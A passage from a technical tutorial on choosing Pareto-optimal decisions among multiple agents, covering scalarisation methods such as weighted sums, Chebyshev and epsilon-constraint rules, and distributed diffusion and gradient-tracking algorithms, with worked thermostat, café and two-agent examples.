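Since 18 degrees is Pareto optimal, the theorem implies that some weights produce it, namely 1, 0 and 0. Strictly positive weights cannot produce it, because any weight on agent 2 or agent 3 raises the average above 18. If every weight must be at least 0.01, the coldest setting the group can reach is 18.09 degrees.

18 degrees differs in the rate at which the agents can trade costs there. Warming the room to 18.1 degrees raises agent 1's cost by 0.01 and lowers agent 3's by 1.39, which is 139 times as much. For a step of 0.01 degrees the ratio is 1,399, and it grows without limit as the step shrinks. Miettinen credits Kuhn and Tucker with first noticing, in 1951, that some Pareto-optimal solutions have undesirable properties of this kind.

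The standard definition that excludes them comes from Geoffrion (1967), in *Proper Efficiency and the Theory of Vector Maximization*. A Pareto-optimal decision x is properly Pareto optimal, or properly efficient, if there is a number M with the following property. Whenever a feasible decision y gives some agent i a lower cost than x does, it gives some agent j a higher one, and

J_i(x) − J_i(y) ≤ M (J_j(y) − J_j(x)).

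The same M must work for every y and every agent i, so no agent can gain out of all proportion to everyone else's losses.

A minimiser of a weighted sum with positive weights is properly Pareto optimal. Miettinen proves this by setting M to N − 1 times the largest ratio between two weights. Suppose moving from a minimiser x to another decision y lowered agent i's cost by more than M times the increase for each agent who loses. Agent i's weighted gain would then be more than N − 1 times any other agent's weighted loss. Since at most N − 1 agents lose, this gain would exceed their total weighted loss, and y would have a lower weighted sum than x.

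Geoffrion also proved the converse for convex problems. Positive weights can therefore select all the properly Pareto-optimal temperatures, which are those strictly between 18 and 25, and no others. If only agents 1 and 3 are in the room, the weights that select 19 degrees are 6/7 and 1/7. The ratio of the weights is the exchange rate between the two agents' costs at that temperature, so a slight warming from 19 degrees lowers agent 3's cost by almost six times as much as it raises agent 1's.

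Requiring positive weights loses little in convex problems. *On the density of properly maximal claims in financial markets* recounts Arrow, Barankin and Blackwell's result that, in a closed, bounded, convex set, properly efficient points come arbitrarily close to every efficient point. *Proper Efficiency and the Linear Vector Maximum Problem* shows that in linear problems, such as splitting the bill, every efficient solution is properly efficient, so this requirement loses nothing.

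Whether a temperature is properly Pareto optimal depends on the agents' cost functions. Suppose the costs are plain distances in degrees instead of squared distances. The Pareto set is still the interval from 18 to 25, but warming the room from 18 to 18.1 now raises agent 1's cost by 0.1 and lowers agent 3's by the same amount. So 18 is properly Pareto optimal, and minimising the weighted sum selects it whenever agent 1 has more than half of the total weight.

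### When the costs are not convex

Two friends want to meet at one of three cafés, and each friend's cost is their walking time in minutes. The costs are (0, 10) for the café next to the first friend, (10, 0) for the one next to the second, and (6, 6) for a café in between. None of the cafés dominates another, so all three are Pareto optimal.

No weighted sum selects the middle café. With weights p and 1 − p, the three sums are 10(1 − p), 10p and 6. The first two add up to 10, so one of them is always at most 5, which is less than 6. *ParetoChat* uses the standard term "unsupported" for points like (6, 6), which no weighted sum can select. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) notes that weighted sums tend to produce extreme solutions, which makes them risky when the shape of the front is not known in advance.

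Such gaps also occur in engineering. De Weer and colleagues study the trade-off in trusses (frameworks of bars) between the volume of material and how much the structure gives under a load. For each of three layouts, choosing the bars' thicknesses is a convex problem. But the best layout changes with the amount of material, and the overall front jumps where the layout changes. The mathematics is the same for one designer with two objectives as for two agents, so a group that must choose between a few types of plan before settling the details can expect similar jumps.

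A gradient-based algorithm may still reach points in such a gap. The previous section showed that, when the costs are smooth and every decision is feasible, each Pareto-optimal decision is a stationary point of some weighted sum, even if it is not a minimiser. *Mapping locally nondominated curves in multiobjective topology optimization of compliance and volume* (2026) points out that a weighted sum can therefore still help to find the missing points, provided the solver accepts local minima or other stationary points.

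The friends could also toss a coin between the two outer cafés. Each then expects to walk 5 minutes, so the toss dominates the middle café if they care about expected minutes. *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2017) proves the general result that weighted sums miss any efficient solution dominated by a mixture of other efficient solutions. Allowing lotteries makes those mixtures available. The set of expected costs becomes convex, the middle café drops out of the Pareto set, and each remaining lottery minimises some weighted sum. If the friends meet every week, they can get the same effect without chance by alternating between the outer cafés.

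The expected costs of (5, 5) make the coin toss look better than it is for a single meeting, because one friend will walk 10 minutes and the other none. The comparison also assumes that a ten-minute walk is twice as bad as a five-minute one. If the friends' discomfort grows with the square of the time, the costs are (0, 100), (36, 36) and (100, 0). The coin toss then has an expected cost of 50 for each friend, so it no longer dominates the middle café, and equal weights now select that café. Squaring keeps each friend's ranking of the cafés but changes their attitude to risk. Harsanyi's theorem, which a later section covers, derives weighted sums from assumptions about agents who judge lotteries by their expected cost.

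### Minimising the worst cost

The friends can reach the middle café without lotteries if they choose the café with the smallest larger cost. The longer walk is 10 minutes for either outer café and 6 for the middle one. With weights added, this rule is Chebyshev scalarisation, after the Russian mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev. It minimises the largest of the numbers

π_k (J_k(w) − z_k),

where z_k is a reference level for agent k. In the conventional form, which *SURFACE* (2026) describes, z_k lies strictly below the lowest cost that agent k could have.

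Every Pareto-optimal decision x minimises this quantity for some choice of positive weights, whether or not the costs are convex. Miettinen proves this by setting π_k = 1/(J_k(x) − z_k), so that all N weighted differences π_k(J_k(x) − z_k) equal 1. A decision with a lower maximum would bring every weighted difference below 1 and so give every agent a lower cost than x does, which is impossible because x is Pareto optimal.

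This rule can select 18 degrees even when all the weights are positive. If z_k is −1 for every agent, weights proportional to 1, 1/5 and 1/50 make the three numbers equal at 18 degrees. A warmer setting increases agent 1's number, and a colder one increases the other two.

Some minimisers, however, are only weakly Pareto optimal. Suppose a fourth café opens with costs (6, 2). It dominates the middle café, but the larger cost is 6 for both, so the rule ranks them equally. Adding a small multiple of the total cost breaks the tie in favour of the better café, although Miettinen notes that the amended rule may no longer reach every Pareto-optimal decision. The maximum also has kinks, which cause trouble for gradient-based methods. The usual remedy is to minimise an extra variable a, subject to a ≥ π_k (J_k(w) − z_k) for every k.

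In the thermostat example, with equal weights and all the reference levels at zero, minimising the worst cost gives 21.5 degrees, halfway between the most extreme ideal points. Agent 2 has no influence on this result. Adding two more agents who prefer 25 degrees would not change it either, but would move the minimiser of the total cost from 21 to 22.6 degrees. Before picking a rule, a group should decide whether the number of agents who share a preference should affect the result.

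Miettinen describes a family of rules in between. Each rule takes the amount by which each agent's cost exceeds its minimum, raises it to the power p, and minimises the weighted sum of the results. With p = 1 the rule agrees with the weighted sum of costs, and as p grows the largest excess matters more. With equal weights, the middle café wins once p is greater than about 1.36.

### Limits and rankings

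Some groups find it easier to state limits than weights. The epsilon-constraint method minimises one agent's cost while keeping each of the others below a chosen limit. If the second friend refuses to walk more than 7 minutes, the middle café is the best remaining one for the first friend. In the room example, minimising agent 3's cost while keeping agent 1's at or below 9 gives 21 degrees, and lowering the limit to 0 gives 18 degrees.

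The method can reach every Pareto-optimal decision, even when the problem is not convex. Miettinen proves that a decision x is Pareto optimal exactly when, for each agent, x minimises that agent's cost among all decisions that leave the other agents no worse off than x does. If x fails this test for some agent, the minimisation finds a decision that dominates x.

Choosing the limits can be difficult. If agents 1 and 3 each insist on a cost of at most 4, no setting is acceptable, because agent 1 needs 20 degrees or less and agent 3 needs 23 or more. A limit of 60 on agent 1's cost, however, has no effect, since that cost is only 49 at agent 3's ideal point. De Weer and colleagues warn of both problems and prefer a method by Pascoletti and Serafini, which starts from a list of limits and raises or lowers them together, in fixed proportions, until they are as tight as possible while some decision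 still meets them. Even a poorly chosen starting list then leads to a weakly Pareto-optimal decision. Chebyshev scalarisation is the special case in which the limits start at z_k and change in proportion to 1/π_k.

The lexicographic method needs only a ranking of the agents. It minimises the first agent's cost, uses the second agent's cost to choose among the ties, and so on down the ranking. The result is always Pareto optimal, whereas giving the lower-ranked agents zero weight can give a dominated decision. In the example with the flat cost, ranking the agent with that cost first leads to 20 degrees rather than the dominated 22, because the other agent's cost breaks the tie.

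But ranking the agents can produce only a few decisions. In the thermostat example, the only possible outcomes are 18, 20 and 25, because each agent has a unique ideal temperature and whoever ranks first gets it. Miettinen objects that the method never allows a small loss for a high-ranked agent in return for a large gain for a lower-ranked one. It suits cases in which the first agent is nearly indifferent between many decisions, or in which its cost should override the others, as a safety requirement might.

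### Units of cost

Chen and Sayed simplify their formulas by folding each weight into its agent's cost, so that π_k J_k becomes the new J_k. This works because multiplying a cost by 4 has the same effect on the sum as multiplying its weight by 4. That equivalence is a problem for a group trying to be fair. The table shows the temperatures that four rules select before and after multiplying agent 3's cost by 4.

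| Rule | Original costs | Agent 3's cost times 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest sum, equal weights | 21 | 23 |
| Smallest worst cost, equal weights | 21.5 | about 22.67 |
| Smallest cost to agent 3, with agent 1's cost at most 9 | 21 | 21 |
| Agent 1 first, then agent 2, then agent 3 | 18 | 18 |

The change of unit moves the decision under the first two rules by up to two degrees, although nobody's preferences between temperatures have changed, because those rules compare one agent's cost with another's. The last two rules never make that comparison, so their decisions stay the same. With suitable units, equal weights can produce any temperature strictly between 18 and 25, so "equal weights" has no meaning until the costs are comparable.

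Minimising the worst cost requires even more comparability, because the result depends on where each agent's scale starts. If agent 1 adds 7 to its cost at every temperature, the temperature that minimises the sum stays at 21 degrees, but the one that minimises the worst cost moves from 21.5 to 21. Measuring each agent's cost from its own minimum removes this effect but doesn't solve the problem of units.

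One reply is to normalise the costs, and Miettinen describes a method that divides each cost by its range over the Pareto set. In the thermostat example the ranges are 49, 25 and 49, and equal weights on the normalised costs give about 20.76 degrees, whatever units the agents started with. But the result now depends on the available options, so removing settings the group would not have chosen can change its choice. If the thermostat goes no higher than 22, the ranges shrink to 16, 4 and 40, and the same procedure gives 20. Normalising also treats every agent's worst case as equally bad, even if one agent would be slightly uncomfortable and another would fall ill.

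Another reply is to agree on a unit, such as money. Each agent might report what it would pay to avoid a given discomfort, and the group would minimise the total in euros. The case for this is strong if the agents can also pay one another. Suppose the costs in the thermostat example are in euros. They are 0, 4 and 49 at 18 degrees, and 9, 1 and 16 at 21 degrees. If the group moves from 18 to 21 degrees and agent 3 pays agent 1 ten euros, the costs become −1, 1 and 26, and all three agents are better off than at 18. When such payments are possible, only decisions that minimise the total can be Pareto optimal, because the agents who gain from moving to the minimiser can compensate those who lose. Without payments the case is weaker. A euro usually matters more to a poor agent than to a rich one, so adding up what people would pay gives rich agents more influence.

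The units problem also affects how people choose weights. Miettinen cites advice from Hobbs that weights should express the rate at which people are willing to trade one cost for another, not the costs' relative importance. A weight of 2 on agent 1 and 1 on agent 3 means the group would let agent 3's cost rise by up to two units to reduce agent 1's cost by one unit. People can judge whether this is reasonable only if they know the units. Some bargaining rules in a later section avoid this problem because changing an agent's unit does not affect the decision they select.

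### Evenly spaced weights

A group may want to compare several Pareto-optimal decisions before choosing one. Generating them with evenly spaced weights can give a very uneven selection. Suppose only agents 1 and 3 are deciding, with agent 3's cost multiplied by 4 as before. Giving agent 3 a weight of 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1, and agent 1 the rest, produces 18, 22, 23.6, about 24.5 and 25 degrees. Four of the five options are at 22 or above, which leaves the group nothing to consider between 18 and 22.

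The reason is that the weights determine a slope on the front, not a position. With two agents and a smooth front, the weighted sum is smallest where the rate at which one agent's cost falls as the other's rises matches the ratio of the weights. Where the front is nearly straight, its slope hardly changes, so a small change in the weights moves the solution a long way. The bill is the extreme case, since its front is straight and the solution jumps from one end to the other as the weights pass through equality. Where the front bends sharply, many different weights lead to almost the same point. Jiang and colleagues describe this as the solution moving along the front at a varying speed as the weight changes. Their method estimates the distance covered at each weight, then picks the weights that divide the total distance into equal parts.

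Das and Dennis proposed normal-boundary intersection in 1998. They proved that evenly spaced parameters give evenly spread points, regardless of the relative scales of the costs. De Weer and colleagues use a similar construction for two costs. They place evenly spaced starting points on the straight line between the two ends of the front and search from each at right angles to it. In their experiments, this worked well on fronts with gaps and sharp bends, where weighted sums and the epsilon-constraint method could leave points bunched in some places and missing in others.

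## How networked agents reach a Pareto-optimal solution by local exchange

Once a group has settled on weights, a central computer that knew every cost could minimise the weighted sum by gradient descent, taking repeated small steps against the average gradient. No agent in a network can compute that average, because each knows only its own cost and hears only from its neighbours. One alternative is to pass a single estimate around a loop through all the agents, with each adjusting it in turn. Chen and Sayed object that finding such a loop is computationally hard in general, and that one broken link stops the process. In their diffusion strategy, every agent keeps its own estimate of the decision, and all agents adjust and exchange their estimates simultaneously. The weights are included in the costs, so the agents aim to minimise the sum J_1 + … + J_N.

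### Three ways to combine averaging with gradient steps

Each round of the adapt-then-combine form has two steps. Agent k, whose current estimate is w_k, first takes a step of size s against the gradient of its own cost:

ψ_k = w_k − s ∇J_k(w_k).

It sends ψ_k to its neighbours, receives theirs, and takes a weighted average as its new estimate:

w_k = a_1k ψ_1 + … + a_Nk ψ_N.

Here a_lk is the weight that agent k gives to agent l. The weights are non-negative, they are zero for agents who are not neighbours, and each agent's weights add up to 1. Together, the weights form the combination matrix.

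An agent therefore needs to know only its own gradient, its step size and the weights it gives to others. Its messages are as long as the decision vector, regardless of the network's size. It never sends its cost function, but this does not guarantee privacy. If there are only two agents and each knows the other's weights and step size, each can calculate the other's averaged estimate. The next message then reveals the other's gradient at that estimate.

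In the combine-then-adapt form, each agent instead averages first and then takes a gradient step from the averaged point. Over many rounds, both forms alternate between averaging and gradient steps and differ mainly in when during the cycle the agents read off their estimates.

The older consensus strategy does both at once:

w_k (new) = a_1k w_1 + … + a_Nk w_N − s ∇J_k(w_k).

The step starts from the neighbourhood average, but the gradient comes from the agent's own previous estimate.

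### Two agents with different ideal points

Suppose agent 1 has the cost w² and agent 2 has the cost (w − 3)². The Pareto set is the interval from 0 to 3, and the sum of the costs is lowest at 1.5. The agents use adapt-then-combine with a step size of 0.1, and each gives a weight of 0.8 to its own value and 0.2 to the other's.

If the agents start at their ideal points, 0 and 3, the first gradient step changes nothing, and averaging moves them to 0.6 and 2.4. In the second round, the gradient steps move them to 0.48 and 2.52, and averaging moves them to about 0.89 and 2.11. After a few more rounds, they settle near 1.15 and 1.85. From then on, the gradient steps in each round move them apart to about 0.92 and 2.08, and averaging returns them to about 1.15 and 1.85.

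We can calculate the remaining gap d = w_2 − w_1. A gradient step changes d to (1 − 2s)d + 6s, and averaging multiplies the result by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The gap stops changing when

d = 9s/(1 + 3s).

The gap between the agents is 0.69 for a step size of 0.1. For a step size of 0.01, it is 0.087, and the agents settle near 1.46 and 1.54. If they had a common minimiser, both would stay there once they reached it, and the gap would be zero at any stable step size.

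The same calculation for the other two methods gives the following resting points.

| Method | Step size 0.1 | Step size 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Adapt-then-combine | 1.15 and 1.85 | 1.46 and 1.54 |
| Combine-then-adapt | 0.92 and 2.08 | 1.43 and 1.57 |
| Consensus | 1.00 and 2.00 | 1.43 and 1.57 |

All these numbers are Pareto optimal, since they lie between 0 and 3, but the agents have not agreed on one. If they need a single decision, they can stop taking gradient steps and keep averaging. Ten more rounds shrink the gap from 0.69 to about 0.004, leaving all the numbers close to 1.5.

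When the agents must decide more than one number, their estimates can fall outside the Pareto set. In the earlier example of two agents who set two dials, the sum of the costs is lowest at 0.8 and 0.2. Adapt-then-combine with the same weights and a step size of 0.1 leaves agent 1's estimate at about 0.54 and 0.14. This estimate is not Pareto-optimal, because setting the dials to 0.57 and 0.08 would be slightly better for both agents.

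The methods also converge for different ranges of step sizes. With the costs w² and (w − 3)², an agent working alone converges for any step size below 1, and so do both forms of diffusion. Consensus multiplies the disagreement between the agents by 0.6 − 2s in each round, where s is the step size. At a step size of 0.9 this factor is −1.2, so the estimates diverge, even though either agent would converge alone. Yuan, Ying and colleagues (2017), in *Exact Diffusion for Distributed Optimization and Learning*, attribute this kind of instability to the consensus step starting from a different point than the one where the agent evaluates its gradient.

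### Constant and shrinking steps

The gap in the two-agent example is roughly proportional to the step size, so the agents can remove it by shrinking their step size towards zero. The step sizes must still add up to infinity, or the agents may stop before they reach the solution. A step size of 1/(2i) in round i meets both requirements.

But shrinking steps make the agents slow to respond to change. Suppose agent 2's ideal point moves from 3 to 5 after round 1,000, which moves the best compromise from 1.5 to 2.5. With a constant step size of 0.1, the average of the two estimates covers 20% of the remaining distance in each round and is within 0.01 of the new target after 21 rounds. With a step size of 1/(2i), the distance left after round n is 1,000/n, so the average is halfway to the target at round 2,000 and comes within 0.01 only at round 100,000.

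Chen and Sayed use constant step sizes because their agents learn from a stream of data in conditions that may change, and an agent stops learning once its step size shrinks to zero.

Even when the problem does not change, agents give up speed to reach the exact solution. Vlaski, Vandenberghe and Sayed (2019), in *Regularized Diffusion Adaptation via Conjugate Smoothing*, point out that agents with exact gradients and constant steps approach a small neighbourhood of the solution at a linear rate, meaning the remaining distance shrinks by a constant factor per round. With shrinking steps, they converge to the solution itself, but more slowly than any linear rate. Making a constant step smaller also slows convergence. If both agents in the example start at 0, their average comes within 0.01 of 1.5 after 23 rounds with a step size of 0.1, and after about 250 rounds with a step size of 0.01.

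### Why the estimates settle down

Chen and Sayed prove that the estimates converge. They treat each round as an averaging step, a gradient step and another averaging step, all applied to the list of every agent's estimates. Adapt-then-combine leaves out the first averaging step, and combine-then-adapt leaves out the last. In the general version, agents may also use their neighbours' gradients.

Suppose the algorithm runs twice from different starting points, and let D be the largest distance between any one agent's estimates in the two runs. Averaging cannot increase D, because a weighted average of differences is never longer than the longest difference.

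The gradient step makes D smaller. Suppose the curvature of an agent's cost always lies between two positive numbers, m and L. When the decision is a single number, the step multiplies the difference between the two runs by a factor between 1 − sL and 1 − sm. If s is positive and less than 2/L, both of these values lie strictly between −1 and 1. The same bound holds for longer decision vectors.

A full round therefore multiplies D by at most a fixed number below 1, so the round is a contraction. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, a contraction on this kind of space has exactly one fixed point, and repeating the contraction converges to that point from any start. In the two-agent example, the curvature is 2, so the limit on the step size is 1, and a step size of 0.1 gives a factor of 0.8.

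This part of the proof shows that the agents stop moving, but not where they stop. It does not require their interests to be compatible. It would also hold for agents who never communicated, each of whom would settle at its own ideal point.

The proof requires smooth costs, so it doesn't cover costs with corners. Vlaski and colleagues handle these by replacing each non-smooth term with a smooth approximation. They show that the squared distance between the original and smoothed solutions is at most proportional to the amount of smoothing.

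### Bias and gradient noise

The bias is the distance between an agent's resting point and the minimiser of the total cost. Chen and Sayed show that the squared bias is of order s², so reducing the step size s tenfold eventually reduces the squared bias a hundredfold. Their proof needs two conditions beyond those above.

First, information from every agent must be able to reach every other agent, and repeated averaging must make their estimates converge. Any connected network meets both conditions if each agent gives some weight to its own estimate.

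Second, the averaging weights and step sizes must together give every agent's cost equal influence. One way is for all agents to use the same step size and a doubly stochastic combination matrix, in which the weights each agent gives and the weights it receives each add up to 1. The two-agent example meets this condition.

Agents that learn from data have a second source of error, because they estimate their gradients from a few observations at a time. Chen and Sayed assume that the resulting noise averages to zero given everything that has happened so far, and that its variance grows no faster than the squared length of the gradient. Under a tighter limit on the step size, the agents' estimates of the solution fluctuate around the fixed point with a mean squared distance of order s.

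When the step size s is small enough, the error from noise, which is of order s, is larger than the squared bias, which is of order s², so Chen and Sayed conclude that the bias can be ignored. How small s must be depends on the problem. The table shows the two errors for either agent in the two-agent example, if each gradient has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1.

| Step size | Squared bias | Variance from noise |
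|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.016 |
| 0.01 | 0.0019 | 0.0013 |
| 0.001 | 0.00002 | 0.00013 |

The bias is the larger error when the step size is above about 0.0065. Agents with strongly conflicting costs and fairly clean data may never use steps small enough to make the bias negligible.

### The portfolio simulation

Chen and Sayed tested the theory on the investment problem described earlier, with ten agents and five assets. Two of the agents know the tax rules and one knows the budget, and penalties in the agents' costs represent these limits. The simulation used a random network that linked agents who were close together. Its weights followed the Metropolis rule, under which neighbours k and l give each other's estimates a weight of 1/max(n_k, n_l), where n_k is the number of agents in k's neighbourhood, including k. Each agent gives the remaining weight to its own estimate, which makes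 the combination matrix doubly stochastic.

The agents that observed returns or fluctuations did not know the underlying averages and had to learn them one observation at a time. Chen and Sayed compared both forms of diffusion with consensus and with a central solver that used all ten agents' gradients in every step. All three distributed methods approached the central solver's accuracy as the step size shrank. Adapt-then-combine had the lowest error, followed by combine-then-adapt and then consensus. At a step size of 0.1, consensus had roughly six times the mean squared error of adapt-then-combine, a gap of about 8 decibels.

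In a separate test with exact gradients, each tenfold reduction in the step size cut the squared bias by a factor of 100, as the theory predicts. Adapt-then-combine had a bias up to 5 decibels lower than consensus did, a factor of about three.

A single simulation cannot establish a general ranking of the methods, though it can confirm that the formulas work in one case. In the two-agent example with a step size of 0.1, consensus settles 0.50 from the target and combine-then-adapt settles 0.58 from it, whereas combine-then-adapt is the more accurate of the two in the simulation. Adapt-then-combine is the most accurate method in both the example and the simulation.

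The simulated problem was also easier than its description suggests. The five assets had independent returns, each with an average of 1 and a variance of 1. Without the penalties, the total cost is therefore −3 times the sum of the investments plus 4 times the sum of their squares, which is lowest with 3/8 of a unit in each asset. This uses 1.875 of a budget of 5 and easily satisfies both tax rules, so the three agents who knew the limits probably had little effect on the outcome.

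The simulation does not quite fit the theorem either. When agents do not share gradients, the theorem requires their costs to be strongly convex. The agents who want high returns have costs that keep falling as the investment grows, so their costs do not meet this condition. The formulas still match the results closely, which suggests that the method can work under weaker conditions.

### Later analyses of the bias

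Arablouei, Doğançay and colleagues (2015), in *On the Asymptotic Bias of the Diffusion-Based Distributed Pareto Optimization*, give a shorter proof that the bias shrinks in proportion to the step size. They also show that when the agents have unequal influence, their estimates still approach a common value as the steps shrink, but generally not the minimiser of the total cost. If agent 1's steps are always twice as large as agent 2's in our example, the two estimates approach 1 instead of 1.5. This decision is still Pareto-optimal, but it minimises 2w² + (w − 3)², a weighted sum that nobody may have intended. The next section explains where such weights come from.

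For a decision with a single number, Arablouei and colleagues' formula for the remaining bias divides a weighted sum of the agents' gradients at the target by the same weighted sum of their curvatures. With weights of 2 and 1, this is (2·3 − 1·3)/(2·2 + 1·2) = 0.5, which is correct. The formula treats the curvatures as constant between the target and the resting point, so it is exact for quadratic costs and approximate for others. They report excellent agreement in simulations with 50 agents, but these used only quadratic costs, so they did not test the approximation.

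*Tight Analysis of Decentralized SGD* (Versini, Mangold and Dieuleveut, 2026) calculates the bias of adapt-then-combine instead of only bounding it, assuming a common step size and symmetric weights. To first order, an agent's deviation from the group average is the step size times the sum of the gradient differences that reach it after one round of averaging, two rounds, and so on. In our example, the gradients at 1.5 are 3 and −3, and each round of averaging multiplies them by 0.6. The sum 0.6 + 0.36 + … is 1.5, so the deviation is 1.5 × 3 × s = 4.5s, half the gap of 9s we found for small steps.

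The calculation also shows that adapt-then-combine has no bias, even if the agents' ideal points differ, when every agent averages equally over the whole network. In that case, a single round removes all the disagreement.

Averaging the agents' final estimates removes the bias in our example because the two costs have the same curvature, but it may not when the curvatures differ. If agent 2's cost is 4(w − 3)² instead, the total cost is lowest at w = 2.4, but at a step size of 0.1 the agents settle near 1.62 and 2.59, which average about 2.11.

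Versini and colleagues propose a correction called Richardson–Romberg extrapolation. The agents run the algorithm with two step sizes, one twice the other, and combine the results so that the first-order errors cancel. With the original costs and step sizes of 0.01 and 0.02, agent 1 settles at 1.4563 and 1.4151. Doubling the first number and subtracting the second gives 1.4975, which reduces the error from 0.044 to 0.0025. The agents can do this without knowing the shape of the network.

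### Removing the bias

Yuan and colleagues explain the bias by showing that diffusion works on a slightly different problem from the one the agents want to solve. Each agent has its own copy of the decision, and the algorithm trades the agents' costs against a penalty for disagreement. In our example, the modified problem is to minimise

w_1² + (w_2 − 3)² + (0.1/s)(w_1 − w_2)².

At a step size of 0.1, the minimiser is w_1 = 1 and w_2 = 2. Consensus settles exactly there because it is gradient descent on this function. Diffusion alternates between steps on the costs and steps on the penalty, so it settles at somewhat different points. In both cases, some disagreement remains because removing it would raise the agents' costs by more than it would lower the penalty. Smaller steps make the penalty larger, which reduces the disagreement.

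Their remedy, exact diffusion, adds a correction between the two steps of adapt-then-combine. After its gradient step, agent k computes

φ_k = ψ_k + (previous w_k − previous ψ_k),

where the previous w_k is the estimate at the end of the last round and the previous ψ_k is the value just after the gradient step in that round. It sends φ_k to its neighbours instead of ψ_k. The term in brackets is the amount by which the last round's correction and averaging together moved the agent. The agents also halve the weights they give to others, so the weights in our example become 0.9 and 0.1.

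To see why the bias disappears, suppose that the agents have stopped moving. Then ψ_k equals its previous value, so φ_k is the agent's estimate. Averaging leaves the estimates unchanged, so in a connected network they are all equal. With a doubly stochastic combination matrix and no correction in the first round, the corrections always add up to zero across the network, so the average estimate moves by −s times the average gradient in every round. Since the average estimate has stopped moving, the average gradient is zero, and for convex costs the agents have therefore reached the minimiser of the total cost.

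In our example both agents now converge to 1.5 with a constant step size of 0.1. This does not contradict the theorem of Shi, Proutiere and Johansson, described earlier, that agents who follow a fixed rule generally cannot settle on the minimiser of their total cost. The theorem applies to agents who react only to their current gradient and current disagreement with their neighbours, whereas exact diffusion also uses information from the previous round.

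Gradient tracking uses memory in another way. Besides its estimate, each agent k keeps a vector y_k, which approximates the average gradient across the network. The agent first sets y_k to its own gradient. In each round it averages y_k with its neighbours' vectors and adds the change in its own gradient since the last round. With a doubly stochastic matrix, the average of the y_k always equals the average of the agents' current gradients. Each agent then moves its estimate against y_k instead of its own gradient. When both agents in our example have settled at 1.5, agent 1's own gradient is still 3, but y_1 is zero, so its estimate stays at 1.5.

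Gradient tracking requires agents to send both their estimates and their y_k, which roughly doubles the communication compared with exact diffusion. But exact diffusion works reliably only with balanced weights. Weights are balanced when any two neighbours influence each other equally, after accounting for each agent's overall influence. Symmetric weights are always balanced. Yuan and colleagues construct a four-agent network with unbalanced weights in which exact diffusion diverges at every step size, while ordinary diffusion still comes close to the solution. They consider gradient tracking the better choice for networks with one-way links.

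### Convergence results from 2025 and 2026

If the agents' gradients are exact, gradient tracking can be as fast as a central solver. In *Exact Worst-case Convergence Rates of Distributed Gradient Tracking Methods*, Tian, Chai and Xu (2026) calculate the best rate that each of two versions can guarantee for every network of a given connectivity and every set of costs with curvature between m and L. They measure connectivity by σ, the largest factor by which a round of averaging can multiply the agents' disagreement. This factor is between 0 and 1, and is 0.6 in our example.

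Adapt-then-combine always has a better guarantee than combine-then-adapt. It matches the best rate of central gradient descent with a fixed step size when σ is at most (L − m)/(3L + m). This threshold is always less than 1/3, so neither version can match central gradient descent's guarantee when σ is 1/3 or more. For example, suppose the curvatures range from 1 to 100 and σ is 0.3. In the worst case, central gradient descent and adapt-then-combine both remove about 2% of the remaining error per round, while combine-then-adapt removes only about 0.24%.

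Noisy gradients change the comparison, because a larger group can also average out more noise. Machine learning researchers usually call diffusion with noisy gradients "decentralised stochastic gradient descent". Versini and colleagues show that, in any connected network, the variance of each agent's estimate is inversely proportional to the number of agents when the steps are small. In the two-agent example, cooperation roughly halves the variance that either agent would have alone.

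*Improved Convergence Analysis of Topology Dependence in Decentralized SGD* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the total error. If the costs are strongly convex and the agents choose a step size suited to the number of rounds, R, the main term in the bound is proportional to the noise variance divided by the product of R and the number of agents. The terms that depend on the network and on the conflict between the agents shrink at least as fast as 1/R². A poorly connected network therefore mainly delays the point at which adding agents helps.

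Kluger and colleagues let each agent sample gradients at one point while it exchanges estimates to prepare the next point. A momentum term compensates for the delay. The table shows how many agents each method can usefully employ with n = 100 million gradient samples in total and ρ = 0.01, a slow network. It leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so only the differences in scale are meaningful.

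| Method | Limit on the number of agents | For n = 10⁸ and ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised stochastic gradient descent, with conflict | ρ n^(1/4) | 1 |
| Gradient tracking | √ρ n^(1/4) | 10 |
| Best earlier method | ρ √n | 100 |
| Kluger and colleagues' method | √ρ n^(3/4) | 100,000 |

They also prove that, for smooth, convex costs, no method in a broad class of gradient-based algorithms can improve on the last limit by more than logarithmic factors.

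For costs that are not convex, the guarantees are weaker. *High-Probability Convergence in Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Gradient Tracking* (2026) bounds the squared gradient of the total cost, averaged over all agents and rounds. A small average means the agents were near Pareto-stationary points in most rounds, but these points need not be Pareto optimal. The bound holds with any chosen probability below 1, and its main term falls with the square root of the product of the number of agents and the number of rounds. Reducing the permitted chance of failure from 1% to 0.01% at most doubles this term, because the term depends on the logarithm of that chance.

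*Pareto-optimal Trade-offs Between Communication and Computation with Flexible Gradient Tracking* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that lets agents take several gradient steps between exchanges, or exchange several times between gradient steps. For non-convex costs, an accelerated version matches the known lower bounds on both the number of iterations and the amount of communication, up to logarithmic factors, provided the agents know how well connected their network is. "Pareto-optimal" in the title refers to the trade-off between communication and computation, while the agents minimise an equally weighted average of their costs.

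## What decides which Pareto-optimal solution the network reaches

In the previous section's example, with costs w² and (w − 3)², making agent 1's steps twice as large as agent 2's moved the outcome from 1.5 to 1. Changing how the agents average their estimates can have the same effect. Suppose agent 1 gives weight 0.8 to its own estimate and 0.2 to agent 2's, while agent 2 gives 0.6 to its own and 0.4 to agent 1's. With adapt-then-combine and a step size of 0.01 for both, they settle near 0.99 and 1.03. The cost functions are unchanged, and nobody has proposed that agent 1 should count for more.

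### From averaging weights to weights on the costs

Chen and Sayed explain such shifts with the Perron vector of the combination matrix. This is the list of positive numbers p_1, …, p_N, adding up to 1, for which

p_l = a_l1 p_1 + … + a_lN p_N

for every agent l. As before, a_lk is the weight that agent k gives to agent l. An agent's entry is therefore the total weight it receives, including from itself, with each giver counted in proportion to the giver's own entry. In the example, p_1 = 0.8p_1 + 0.4p_2, so p_1 is twice p_2 and the Perron vector is (2/3, 1/3).

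To see why these numbers matter, take the average of the agents' estimates weighted by the Perron vector. When the agents average with their neighbours, agent l's value enters the new weighted average with a total weight of a_l1 p_1 + … + a_lN p_N, which is p_l again. Averaging therefore leaves this number unchanged, and only the gradient steps move it. If agent k uses step size s_k, they move it by minus the sum of the terms p_k s_k ∇J_k. That sum must be zero once the estimates have stopped moving. For small steps the estimates are all close to one decision, so that decision approximately minimises

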